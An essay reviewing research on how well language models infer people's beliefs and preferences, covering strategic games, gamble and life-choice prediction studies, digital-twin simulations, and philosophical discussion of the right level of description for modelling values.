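The strongest evidence that models can apply what they infer comes from games in which a player who misjudges the opponent loses points. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of several models. In one game, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices and accounted for how its own choices would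 affect the player's expectations.

Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, which raised its average payoff per round from 18.5 to 27.8. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were less accurate than chance, so a higher payoff does not always mean that a model has predicted its opponent's moves correctly.

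The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not reason about the player, and the most sophisticated reasoned about what the player expected it to do. People did slightly worse as the opponent became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better and beat the human average at every level. GPT-5 had the advantage of no time limit and a written record of the last ten rounds, which people had to remember. But it still had to work out from that record how the opponent was reasoning, and it did so more accurately than people.

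GPT-5 thus did well at applying this kind of reasoning in the games but still made mistakes about Mary's crisps. The games' prompt makes it obvious that the opponent's thinking matters, and every round corrects mistakes, whereas in the supermarket the model has to notice for itself that what Mary does not know is relevant. An assistant helping somebody with their shopping would usually have to notice this kind of thing without such prompts or corrections.

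### Whether this amounts to the folk concept of belief

Qwen could have a concept of belief even though it uses the same machinery for beliefs, photographs and lists. On Lewis's account, a belief is whatever fills the role that people give to beliefs. A component can fill that role for Alice and also be useful for photographs, just as people use the same arithmetic for money and for apples. Sahin and colleagues asked where Alice would go, so in that simple case the signal also helps to predict an action.

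But a photograph fills very little of the role. If Bob phones Alice to say he has moved the truck, her belief changes but the photograph doesn't. She might also disbelieve him, or pretend not to know. A model that treated Alice as a kind of camera would pass the basic test but get these cases wrong. Sahin and colleagues did not test what happens when characters receive further messages. Such a test would give better evidence about whether the model has the folk concept than the overlap with photographs does.

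Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, similarly complain that most tests do not check whether a model has a coherent account of how mental states cause behaviour. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes this causal understanding from an associative kind, which could link situations to typical reactions without working out what somebody thinks. Associations may be enough to understand Mary on an ordinary shopping trip, but they are less useful to a machine considering an action that nobody has written about, because it has to work out how the action would change people's beliefs and what they would do as a result.

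Whether language models have beliefs and desires of their own is a separate question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal states that represent the world. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also act on stable goals, which real beliefs and desires would require. Steiner's proposal requires only that a machine represent what David wants and that the system around it act on that representation, even if the machine wants nothing itself.

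Almost all of this evidence concerns belief, because the desires in these tests are given or obvious. The wine story states that David wants to put out the wine, Alice has made a note to buy tacos, and the rules of the games determine what the opponent is trying to win. *SimpleToM* relies on shoppers not wanting mouldy crisps, a desire hardly anybody disputes. Sahin and colleagues say that their results do not address how models infer desires.

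A model that infers beliefs well may not infer desires well. A story that specifies what David saw also determines what he should believe, but a complete record of what a dieter eats does not determine what she wants. Detecting a mismatch between a person's mental state and the world would not be enough either, because false beliefs and unfulfilled desires both involve one. A helpful machine should respond to a false belief by correcting it, and to an unfulfilled desire by changing the world.

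A model still has to track beliefs to infer desires, as in the example of the kitchen cupboards. But if David finds no wine in the garage and serves beer instead, even a model that correctly inferred his belief has to infer whether he wanted the wine and gave up on it or never much cared about it.

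## Whether the recovered model gets preferences right

A model that interprets David exactly as his friends would may still be wrong about whether he wanted the wine, because his friends may be wrong. Premise 4, that the model recovered by training gets people's preferences right, therefore needs testing against people's choices as well as their conclusions about each other. Two studies compared models' predictions with people's choices and got apparently opposite results. In one, models misjudged how people gamble, while in the other, a model predicted which life story a person would choose more accurately than another person's choice did.

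### Gambles and sweets

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on two tasks from psychology. Newer models have long since overtaken all five. In the first task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, such as a certain $4 or a 50% chance of $10. Liu and colleagues took 9,831 of these problems from an existing dataset, each with answers from at least 15 people.

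The obvious benchmark is expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The 50% chance has an expected value of $5, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take it over the $4. People follow this rule loosely. The share who chose a gamble correlated at 0.48 with whether it had the higher expected value. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, predicted that people would almost always follow the rule. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with expected value and at only 0.61 with people's choices.

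As models became more capable, their predictions matched people somewhat better but moved towards expected value much faster. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, had correlations of 0.57 with expected value and 0.46 with people. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's answers followed expected value less closely (0.41) but matched people no better (0.60). The best-fitting account of these answers was that the model ignored the probabilities in some problems. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

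The second task was to infer preferences from choices. In 2017 Alan Jern and colleagues had shown people 47 of someone else's choices between groups of sweets. The participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. Another version used electric shocks instead of sweets. Accepting one shock to avoid two is little evidence of liking it.

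Liu and colleagues had the models compare these choices two at a time, across 1,081 pairs, and combined the answers into a ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. People's own ranking for sweets correlated at 0.98 with a calculation that assumes a noisily rational chooser and applies Bayes' rule. People treat each other as more rational than they are, and GPT-4o had learned this way of interpreting people, which differs from how they actually choose.

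One possible reason is that authors and editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication, so text makes people look more sensible than they are. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices on the same gambles, so it is unclear whether people's predictions would have leaned as far towards expected value as GPT-4o's did. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they themselves were, which suggests that people err in the same direction as GPT-4o but doesn't show whether they err by as much.

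### What a wrong planner costs

Suppose a woman can have $4.50 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and takes the $4.50. The gamble has an expected value of $5, so an observer who assumes that people maximise expected value has to conclude that she wants something besides money. She may disapprove of gambling, or dislike suspense enough to give up 50 cents to avoid it.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles, offered a different explanation. People act as if they replaced each probability $p$ with a weight $w(p)$. In 1992 they proposed the formula

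$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ there is no distortion. Their estimate for gains was 0.61, which turns a 50% chance into a weight of about 42%, a 90% chance into 71%, and a 1% chance into between 5% and 6%. The woman then values the gamble at about $4.20, so she takes the $4.50. An observer who knows about probability weighting infers only that she prefers more money to less.

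The two observers will disagree about what she will do if she is next offered a choice between $2 for certain and a 1% chance of $100. The first, who now believes she dislikes gambling, expects her to take the $2. The second calculates that the gamble feels worth about $5.50 to her and expects her to choose it. If the first observer were an assistant managing her savings, it would avoid risks she would gladly take. The second would predict her choices better but would still need a normative assumption to decide whether her weighting of probabilities is a mistake to correct or part of what she wants.

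A single fixed curve would also mislead. She would make the same first choice without distorting any probability if $10 were worth less than twice as much to her as $4.50. The curve also depends on the task. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares risky choices by people and models, estimates $\gamma$ for people at 0.13 when the gambles were explicit and 0.83 when they were only implicit. With explicit gambles, its estimate for GPT-5.1 is 1.16, and prospect theory fitted the model's choices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00 compared with 0.67 for people.

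Models can also infer a preference from a choice that gives no evidence of one. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT-4o learned that people had chosen 28 units of one currency, Tenits, over 26 of another, Tanas. In every query it concluded that people preferred Tenits. It then favoured options in Tenits in its own choices, almost as strongly as when people really did prefer the currency.

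### Choosing between whole lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists, offers more encouraging evidence. It tests the "revelation conjecture", that a suitably prompted language model's choices give statistical information about human preferences. The conjecture doesn't require the model to understand anyone. Its forms range from the weakest, which claims only that preferences estimated from the model's choices are not independent of those estimated from people's, to the strongest, which claims that the two estimates coincide.

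A research assistant wrote 28 life stories by November 2022, before language models were in wide use. Half are about women and half about men, and each has a few paragraphs on the person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. The researchers paired stories about people of the same sex and varied the details at random. Each person dies between the ages of 60 and 90, in a year from 2000 to 2019, and earns between two-thirds and four-thirds of a baseline income for their job. About a quarter of the pairs mention hardship at work in one of the two stories, and about a quarter mention good health. This produced 21,270 different pairs.

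In spring 2025, Americans recruited online read six pairs each and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Many returned about four weeks later to judge another six, including one they had already seen. The researchers excluded people who rushed or failed checks for AI use, which left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, and weighted the sample to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, either answering at once or reasoning first. The human results were still unpublished, so GPT-5.4 could not have learned them in training.

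Two people who read the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. Since people chose each story about equally often, the correlation between their choices is the 61% who agreed minus the 39% who did not, or 0.22. GPT-5.4's choice correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered at once and at 0.36 when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4 therefore predicted which life an American would choose better than another American's choice did.

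### Noise and disagreement

This does not mean GPT-5.4 knows people better than they know each other. One American's answers predict another's poorly, partly because tastes differ and partly because people answer inconsistently. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these causes with a simple model in which people follow their true preferences most of the time and answer at random otherwise.

Let $h$ be the share of random answers. When someone sees the same pair twice, the two answers are related only if neither is random, so the correlation between them is $(1-h)^2$. The measured correlation was 0.489, which makes $h$ about 0.30. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent. Its repeated answers correlated at 0.83 without reasoning, which implies that 9% were random, and at 0.88 with reasoning, which implies 6%.

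Noise alone cannot explain why different people agree so little. If it could, two people would agree as often as one person agrees with their earlier self. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between two people from 0.217 to $0.217/0.489 \approx 0.44$. Abdel Haq and colleagues add an assumption about how opinion varies from one pair of lives to another, and estimate that on average 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other.

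Even a model that always knew what the majority preferred would often be wrong about individuals. Its correlation with a random person would be at most

$$(1 - 0.30) \times (1 - 0.09) \times (0.80 - 0.20) \approx 0.38$$

The first two factors allow for noise in the person's answers and in GPT-5.4's, and the third allows for people who disagree with the majority. GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.33 is 86% of this ceiling. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 92% of a slightly higher ceiling. Abdel Haq and colleagues report these percentages as the rates at which GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference.

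Both rates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the rate for direct answers could be as low as 63% or as high as 100%. Dividing by the ceiling also treats a miss as an uninformative answer. If GPT-5.4 instead picked the less popular life whenever it missed, the same correlations would imply rates of about 93% and 96%.

The results for gambles and life stories are closer than they look. Liu and colleagues compared predictions with a group's average choice, which is easier to match than one person's. Dividing GPT-5.4's correlations by the square root of 0.217 estimates its correlations with the average choice of a very large group, giving about 0.70 without reasoning and 0.76 with it. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.61 on gambles is not far below these estimates.

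GPT-4o's errors differ more between gambles and lives than its overall accuracy does. The value of a gamble can be calculated, and GPT-4o's errors on gambles leaned towards the calculated answer. There is no formula for how good a life was, but people write a great deal about which lives they envy or pity. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that novels, obituaries and online discussions of career regret all contain such judgements.

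### Income, years and hardship

It is easier to match the majority's view of which of two lives is better than to estimate how much better it is. A helpful machine often needs that estimate, for example to advise someone on whether a higher salary is worth a more stressful job. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each randomised detail affected choices and divided that by the effect of income, which gives the detail's value in income. Random answers weaken every effect by the same proportion, so they don't change this ratio.

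They first estimated the overall value of each of the 28 stories, leaving aside the randomised details. A value of 0.5 means that the story's advantage over the average story is as attractive as 65% more income. Plotting GPT-5.4's values against people's gave a slope of 1.00 for direct answers and 1.28 with reasoning. A slope of 1 means that GPT-5.4's values are as spread out as people's. Neither estimate differs reliably from 1. People's values accounted for 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's values for direct answers, but only 58% with reasoning.

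The prices of particular details were less accurate. The percentages below follow from the effects that Abdel Haq and colleagues report.

| GPT-5.4's price compared with people's | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A longer life | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

Only the 127% figure is clearly more than chance. Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions of which life people would choose but worsened its estimates of the trade-offs they would make. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may focus the model on the most striking features of a story, which helps it predict the choice but not weigh income against years of life. An assistant that relied on the reasoned answers would give up more than twice as much of someone's income for extra years of life as people themselves would.

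GPT-5.4's direct answers had a different fault, a bias towards whichever story came second. People were slightly biased towards the first, but the model's bias was about five times as large. The researchers could correct for this because they had shown thousands of pairs, but someone who asks an assistant about a single decision cannot.

### The same choice for different reasons

A model can also choose as people do while weighing things differently. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with everyday products such as jam. They start from a theory in which a shopper values each jar at

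$$u = \alpha_Q\, q - \alpha_P\, p$$

where $q$ is quality, $p$ is price, and the two weights depend on the setting. In an organic farm shop, people think of jam as a treat, so they attend more to quality and less to price. In a convenience store they think of it as a staple and do the reverse.

Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, chose between cheaper and better versions of 100 products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. The models responded much as people do, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the better product when it was a treat. But when Sun and colleagues varied prices and qualities to find the weight the models gave to each, both weights moved in the direction the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. Only one weight did in 62%, and neither did in 12%.

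Suppose a fancy jam costs $3 more than a plain one, and a shopper normally values its extra quality at $2, yet she buys it in a farm shop. The setting may have doubled the weight she gives to quality, making the difference worth $4 to her, or it may have added $2 of appeal to anything fancy. Both accounts explain the purchase, but they predict different choices if she is offered another fancy jam that costs $2.50 more than the plain one and has half the extra quality of the first. Under the first account, the extra quality is worth $2 to her, so she doesn't buy the jam. Under the second, it is worth $1 plus the $2 bonus, so she does. A model that had learned the wrong account would predict her first choice correctly but not her second.

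Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and with earlier research on shoppers, but did not ask people the same questions. They also left GPT-5.4 out of the analysis of weights because they could not see the probabilities behind its answers. The study therefore shows that agreement about choices is weak evidence of the right weights, but not that GPT-5.4's agreement with people about lives comes from the wrong ones.

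Betting shows a similar difference. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people in a game where players bet on which colour of box hides a coin. People bet cautiously when the colours were nearly balanced and raised their bets as the odds improved. The models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, and scored better than people did. But according to equations fitted to the bets, all five models distorted probabilities more than people did, so "too rational" only partly describes how models differ from people.

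### Text or feedback

GPT-5.4's agreement with people about lives might come from human feedback instead of text, as might GPT-3's answers about Kasparov. Two studies provide conflicting evidence on this.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier 16 classic psychology questions. In one question about preferences, people receive $1,000 and choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Most take the certain $500. But when people receive $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000, most gamble, although the possible final sums are the same. On the six preference questions, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, and Claude 3 Opus to four. But on questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability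 from evidence, larger and newer models gave more rational answers.

Bini and colleagues guess that human feedback explains the models' human-like answers to questions about preferences. The exception was the question on probability weighting, where the four largest models all gave some answers that were neither rational nor human-like.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, ran a more direct test. They compared models trained only to predict text with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to be assistants. Using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, they measured how much probability each model gave to what the participants did. The models trained only to predict text did better in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models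 trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But in the Qwen models, the difference grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the versions trained only to predict text improved.

This is better evidence than a comparison between generations of models, which differ in size, data and other ways. It suggests that models learn how people behave mainly from text, and lose a little of that knowledge when developers train them to give correct and helpful answers. It is still unknown whether the same is true of preferences between lives. Abdel Haq and colleagues did not test a model without this later training, because such a model may not consistently answer a question with two options.

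They also asked GPT-5.4 to choose a life, not to infer what someone else wanted from their behaviour. Choosing in another person's place is one way to predict what they would choose, and simulation theorists say people do this. But a value learner usually has to infer wants from behaviour, and the evidence from the sweets and the gambles is more relevant to that inference.

### Predicting one person

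An assistant serves a particular person, who will often be in the minority. If opinion splits 80 to 20 on average, a system that always followed the majority's preference would choose the wrong option for one person in five.

One approach is to train a model on individuals' choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues created Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Given what a new participant had done so far in an experiment, Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice they actually made next, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments unlike any in its training, such as one on logical reasoning.

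Critics doubt that Centaur does this by understanding the participants. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests in which researchers removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models did on all four. On two, it did so even when given only the participant's sequence of button presses. Its predictions were better with the proper instructions, so it did use them, but it evidently also relied on patterns in the presses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

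Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". To a psychologist, this criticism means that Centaur doesn't explain behavior. The problem is more basic for a value learner, because even a perfect prediction of someone's next button press is compatible with any goal.

The other approach is to tell an ordinary model about the person. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about money, work, risk and long life. Neither meaningfully improved its predictions. Binz and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from personal details in their 2026 collection of experiments.

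More information about a person helps, but not always by much. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions and asked it to answer new ones as that person. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, these "digital twins" scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The personal information also made the model somewhat better at telling people apart, raising the average correlation between its answers and the real people's from 0.08 to 0.20.

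The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when the people could not. In a classic experiment on defaults, the twins tended to stay with the preselected option, as people do, but they did not in a new experiment designed to show the same effect. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins were reproducing published results from the model's training data.

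*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) had more success with 1,052 Americans. A later version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, and also filled in surveys. Claude then answered questions from a national social survey as that person, without having seen their own answers.

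Given only a person's demographic details, the model matched their answers 60.4% of the time, little better than always giving the most common answer. With the interview and surveys, it matched them 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the interview and surveys closed well over half of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographics alone and people's own consistency. Removing a random 80% of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

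But none of this helped Claude predict choices about money. The same people played five games for real payments, such as deciding how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's predictions were off by 0.27 on average with demographic details and by 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Claude's predictions were biased towards the choices that would earn the most, and the interviews did not reduce this bias. Training another model on other participants' answers and choices made its predictions too generous instead.

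Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how those values affect behaviour when something is at stake. So premise 4 is well supported for what a typical person says they would choose, and for what a particular person says after talking at length about themselves, but much less so for what that person will do. This gap may matter less to a value learner than to a psychologist, since someone who keeps most of the money in a game may sincerely want to be more generous. But anyone who discounts the model's errors about behaviour for this reason can no longer use its predictions of behaviour to check whether it represents what people want.

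## What makes a level of description right for modelling preferences

The life stories that GPT-5.4 compared were summaries that already left out details such as what each person ate for breakfast. A machine that infers people's preferences from raw observations must itself select which details to keep. Premise 5 is that language is a good way to make this selection, and judging that requires a standard for what makes a selection good.

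### Which states a level can merge

Floridi defines a level of abstraction by its observables. Any set of observables also determines a function, which is easier to reason about. Let $S$ be the set of detailed states of the world and $L$ a set of coarser ones. A level is then a function

$$\phi : S \to L$$

that sends each detailed state to the coarse state that describes it. The level merges two detailed states if it sends both to the same coarse state. For example, the question "Is Charlie at the gym?" gives a level with two coarse states, yes and no, and it merges all the arrangements of atoms that put him on the premises.

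Suppose that $R(s)$ is what a detailed state $s$ is worth to Charlie. His preferences can be stated at the level $\phi$ if some function $V$ on the coarse states satisfies $R(s) = V(\phi(s))$ for every $s$. Such a function exists exactly when

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; R(s) = R(s')$$

Any two states that the level merges must be equally preferred. Otherwise, $V$ would need two different values for the same coarse state.

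| What Charlie is doing | Worth to him | Is he at the gym? | Is he training, and with whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a friend | 10 | yes | yes, with a friend |
| Training alone | 6 | yes | yes, alone |
| Sitting in the car park | 0 | yes | no |

"At the gym" is too coarse, because it merges states worth 10, 6 and 0. A machine restricted to that level could use the average value of a visit. If Charlie has trained with his friend on half of his visits, trained alone on 40% and stayed in the car park on 10%, that average is 7.4, so the machine would send him to the gym rather than to a film worth 7. The average is accurate for past visits, but on an evening when the friend is ill, the gym is worth 6 at most and Charlie should see the film. The level in the last column avoids this mistake.

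A level can also be too fine. In an hour of training at 120 beats a minute, Charlie's heart beats 7,200 times. A level that recorded only whether each beat came slightly early or slightly late would have $2^{7200}$ states for that hour, or about $10^{2167}$. Charlie's preferences can be stated at this level, since a finer level can state whatever a coarser one can. But he has no preference between most of its states, and a machine could not learn how much he values each one separately. If he trained every day for 60 years, he would pass through only about 22,000 of them, and nothing at that level indicates that tomorrow's session will resemble today's. A few differences between heartbeats do matter, because one pattern is a heart attack, but a coarser level can capture them by adding the single observable "Is he well?"

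The definition therefore rules out levels that are too coarse but doesn't choose among the rest. Choosing the coarsest level that still works would be a mistake, because it merges all states of equal worth. If dinner with Charlie's sister is also worth 10, it becomes the same state as training with his friend. The only observable left is the number, which a machine could use to rank outcomes but not to learn what Charlie likes about either evening.

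In *The AI is the model*, Steiner adds that people often care about duration and change, so the detailed states have to be whole histories of the world. A list of what every possible history is worth would be too big to build or use, so any practical machine needs a compressed description. Steiner denies that there is "One True Level Of Abstraction" for that description.

### Prediction and economy

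At least four standards could pick out a level:

- Prediction: the level that gives the most accurate predictions of what people do.
- Economy: the cheapest level that is adequate for the task.
- Common use: the level at which people describe each other.
- Endorsement: the level at which people would want others to describe them, after thinking about it.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner rejected predictive accuracy as the test for the right level of description, because the best predictor may contain no beliefs or desires. Steiner thinks human values appear only in "a narrow zone of abstraction", above biology and below population statistics. Training a machine only to predict accurately pushes it towards lower levels.

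A reader objected that people do care about biology, since they want healthy bodies, and about populations, since they want many people to live happy lives. Steiner replied that the point was about the terms in which people care about these things. Someone who wants to stay healthy uses the fairly abstract word "healthy" without specifying what each organ should do. With today's medicine, a machine that served this abstract wish and one that preserved the person's organs might do the same things. With much better technology, the two machines would act differently, because someone who wants to be healthy may be content to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep their organs as they are would refuse. People's behaviour today fits both wishes, so predicting it accurately doesn't show which one a person has.

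The reader also argued, correctly by the definition above, that a machine with a more detailed model could express human values in its own terms. But it could also use that model to express countless other preferences that fit the same evidence. The reader proposed that the machine find examples where the plausible candidates differ and ask people about them. Steiner doubted that people answer reliably about situations far from their experience, where they often contradict themselves. Asking would probably work for the cyborg, because the question makes sense to the person answering it. If the candidates differed over the chemistry of a cell, the machine would first have to translate the difference into something the person cares about, and it would already need a suitable level of description to do that.

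Economy has a precise form in the work of Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They study "construals", simplified pictures of a task that include some causes and effects and ignore others. The value of a construal $c$ is

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the simplified picture, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real world, and $C(c)$ is the number of causes and effects in the picture. Suppose that crossing a room safely is worth 10, that falling over the sofa costs 4, and that the coffee table is well out of the way. Someone who considers no furniture gets 6. Someone who considers only the sofa gets $10 - 1 = 9$, and someone who considers both gets 8. The best picture includes the sofa and leaves out the table.

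Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the theory. A later experiment with 78 people used mazes in which some important obstacles stood far from the best path, so closeness to the path could not explain the results. Participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was real. The researchers fitted the answers using their theory's predictions together with ten alternatives, and removing the theory's predictions worsened the fit most.

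*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people can find a good simplification of a task without first considering everything in it, because they build the simplification as they go. In its model, a person imagines the next few steps, looks where those steps lead, and adds an object when it turns out to matter. If so, people can change the level at which they see a task partway through a plan.

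But people can have preferences about details they leave out of their plans. A person who ignores the coffee table while planning still minds bruising a shin on it. The formula can determine which details to leave out only because $U$ already specifies what the person wants, and Ho and colleagues assume that the simplified task has the same utilities as the real one. A machine therefore can't use this standard to learn what somebody wants, because it would need $U$ to tell whether a description is adequate.

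One way to choose a level of description is to look for concepts that describe the world in general efficiently. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* argues that some concepts are more natural than others, because most systems that learn about our universe efficiently would tend to use them. This would narrow the choice, since "tree" is probably more natural than "tree or Tuesday". But a concept that is useful for learning about the universe may still merge things whose differences matter greatly to one person.

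### Wanting something under a description

In the Greek story, Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. Philosophers say that people want things under a description. Oedipus wants the marriage under the description "marrying Jocasta" but would be horrified by it under the description "marrying my mother".

Suppose that marrying Jocasta is worth 10 to Oedipus if she is unrelated to him and -100 if she is his mother. A level of description that records only the bride's name merges these two possibilities. Oedipus plans at that level, so his description is too coarse by his own standards. He doesn't notice because he thinks one of the possibilities is ruled out. Describing the wedding in more physical detail would not help, because the relevant event was his birth.

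To predict that Oedipus will marry Jocasta, a machine has to model her as he sees her, which means leaving out that she is his mother. His neighbours in Thebes, describing him in the ordinary way, would also say that he wants to marry Jocasta. A machine that acted on that description would help arrange the wedding. It is better to choose the description Oedipus would endorse if he knew the facts, because he would then insist that anyone helping him keep track of who his relatives are.

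In *A Theory of Action Identification*, the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner start from a similar observation, that people can describe any action in many ways. A man who switches on a burglar alarm is moving a finger, setting the alarm and protecting his family. Vallacher and Wegner remark that people insist they know what they are doing, even when interrupted in a moment of confusion or woken from sleep. Any answer people give selects one of many possible descriptions.

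How a helpful machine describes a person's action determines what it counts as a substitute. Suppose a man moves his finger to set off an alarm because he wants to protect his family, but the alarm is broken. He would be glad if the machine rang a neighbour. Moving a different finger would not satisfy him, although it is physically much closer to what he was doing.

In Vallacher and Wegner's theory, people tend to describe an action at the highest level at which they can still carry it out, and attend to details when it becomes difficult. An experienced driver describes what they are doing as going to work, while a learner describes it as pressing the clutch. The level people commonly use for an action therefore varies between people, and for the same person as the action gets easier or harder.

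Other people can also change the description. In an experiment reported in *The Emergence of Action*, some participants drank coffee from unwieldy cups, which made them think about the details of drinking. The researchers suggested to participants that drinking coffee was a way of either seeking or avoiding stimulation. Those with unwieldy cups were more likely to accept the suggestion than those with normal cups, and they then turned their music up or down accordingly. This one experiment is weak evidence about more important choices, but it shows how a machine could change what somebody wants by drawing attention to details and then offering a description.

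Common use also fails when a preference has no name. A woman may always buy her bread from one bakery rather than another, although she would describe their loaves in the same words. Roboticists meet this problem when they use a language model to choose which features of a scene a robot should attend to, because the person may care about a feature they have not put into words. The woman's purchases would show that there is a difference, so prediction does better here than common use. She would presumably also endorse a model that included the difference, even if neither she nor the machine could describe it.

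### Being modelled as one wishes

Steiner came to prefer endorsement by the person being modelled as the criterion. *New year, new research agenda post* gives the example of a smoker. A machine could predict the smoker's behaviour well by assuming a desire for cigarettes, but the smoker wants anyone modelling them to treat the cigarettes as an addiction. Steiner calls such preferences about how others should interpret one's preferences "higher-order" and wants a machine to learn them along with the rest.

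Steiner sketched a procedure for a machine with unlimited computing power:

1. Generate a huge variety of models that predict the world, each of which includes a claim about what people value.
2. Score the models with some starting rules, for example by how well they predict, how simple they are, and whether they agree with examples that people have labelled as good.
3. Combine the values in the high-scoring models, and look among them for preferences about modelling itself.
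4. Change the rules to respect those preferences a little better, and start again.

Steiner admits that several steps need "miracles". One is finding starting rules that favour models whose values concern human-scale things, such as dancing or catching a bus, over models whose values concern fundamental physics. Under premise 5, that scale would come from language.

Steiner argues that imitating what people write about values is not enough. A perfect imitator might not approve of the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, because the people it imitates would not recognise them. Steiner also objects that it would ignore human irrationality. This second objection is overstated, because writers constantly describe smoking as an addiction and a model can learn that from them. Steiner's more careful version is that language models are good at stating how people want to be modelled, but it is hard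 to get them to revise their model of a person in response. The models that misjudged Mary and her mouldy crisps similarly failed to use information they had about a person.

### What a ranking leaves out

Some researchers think preferences are themselves the wrong level of description. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against what they call the preferentist approach, which makes four claims: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a machine serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying their preferences added together. The approach is widespread. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most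 never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

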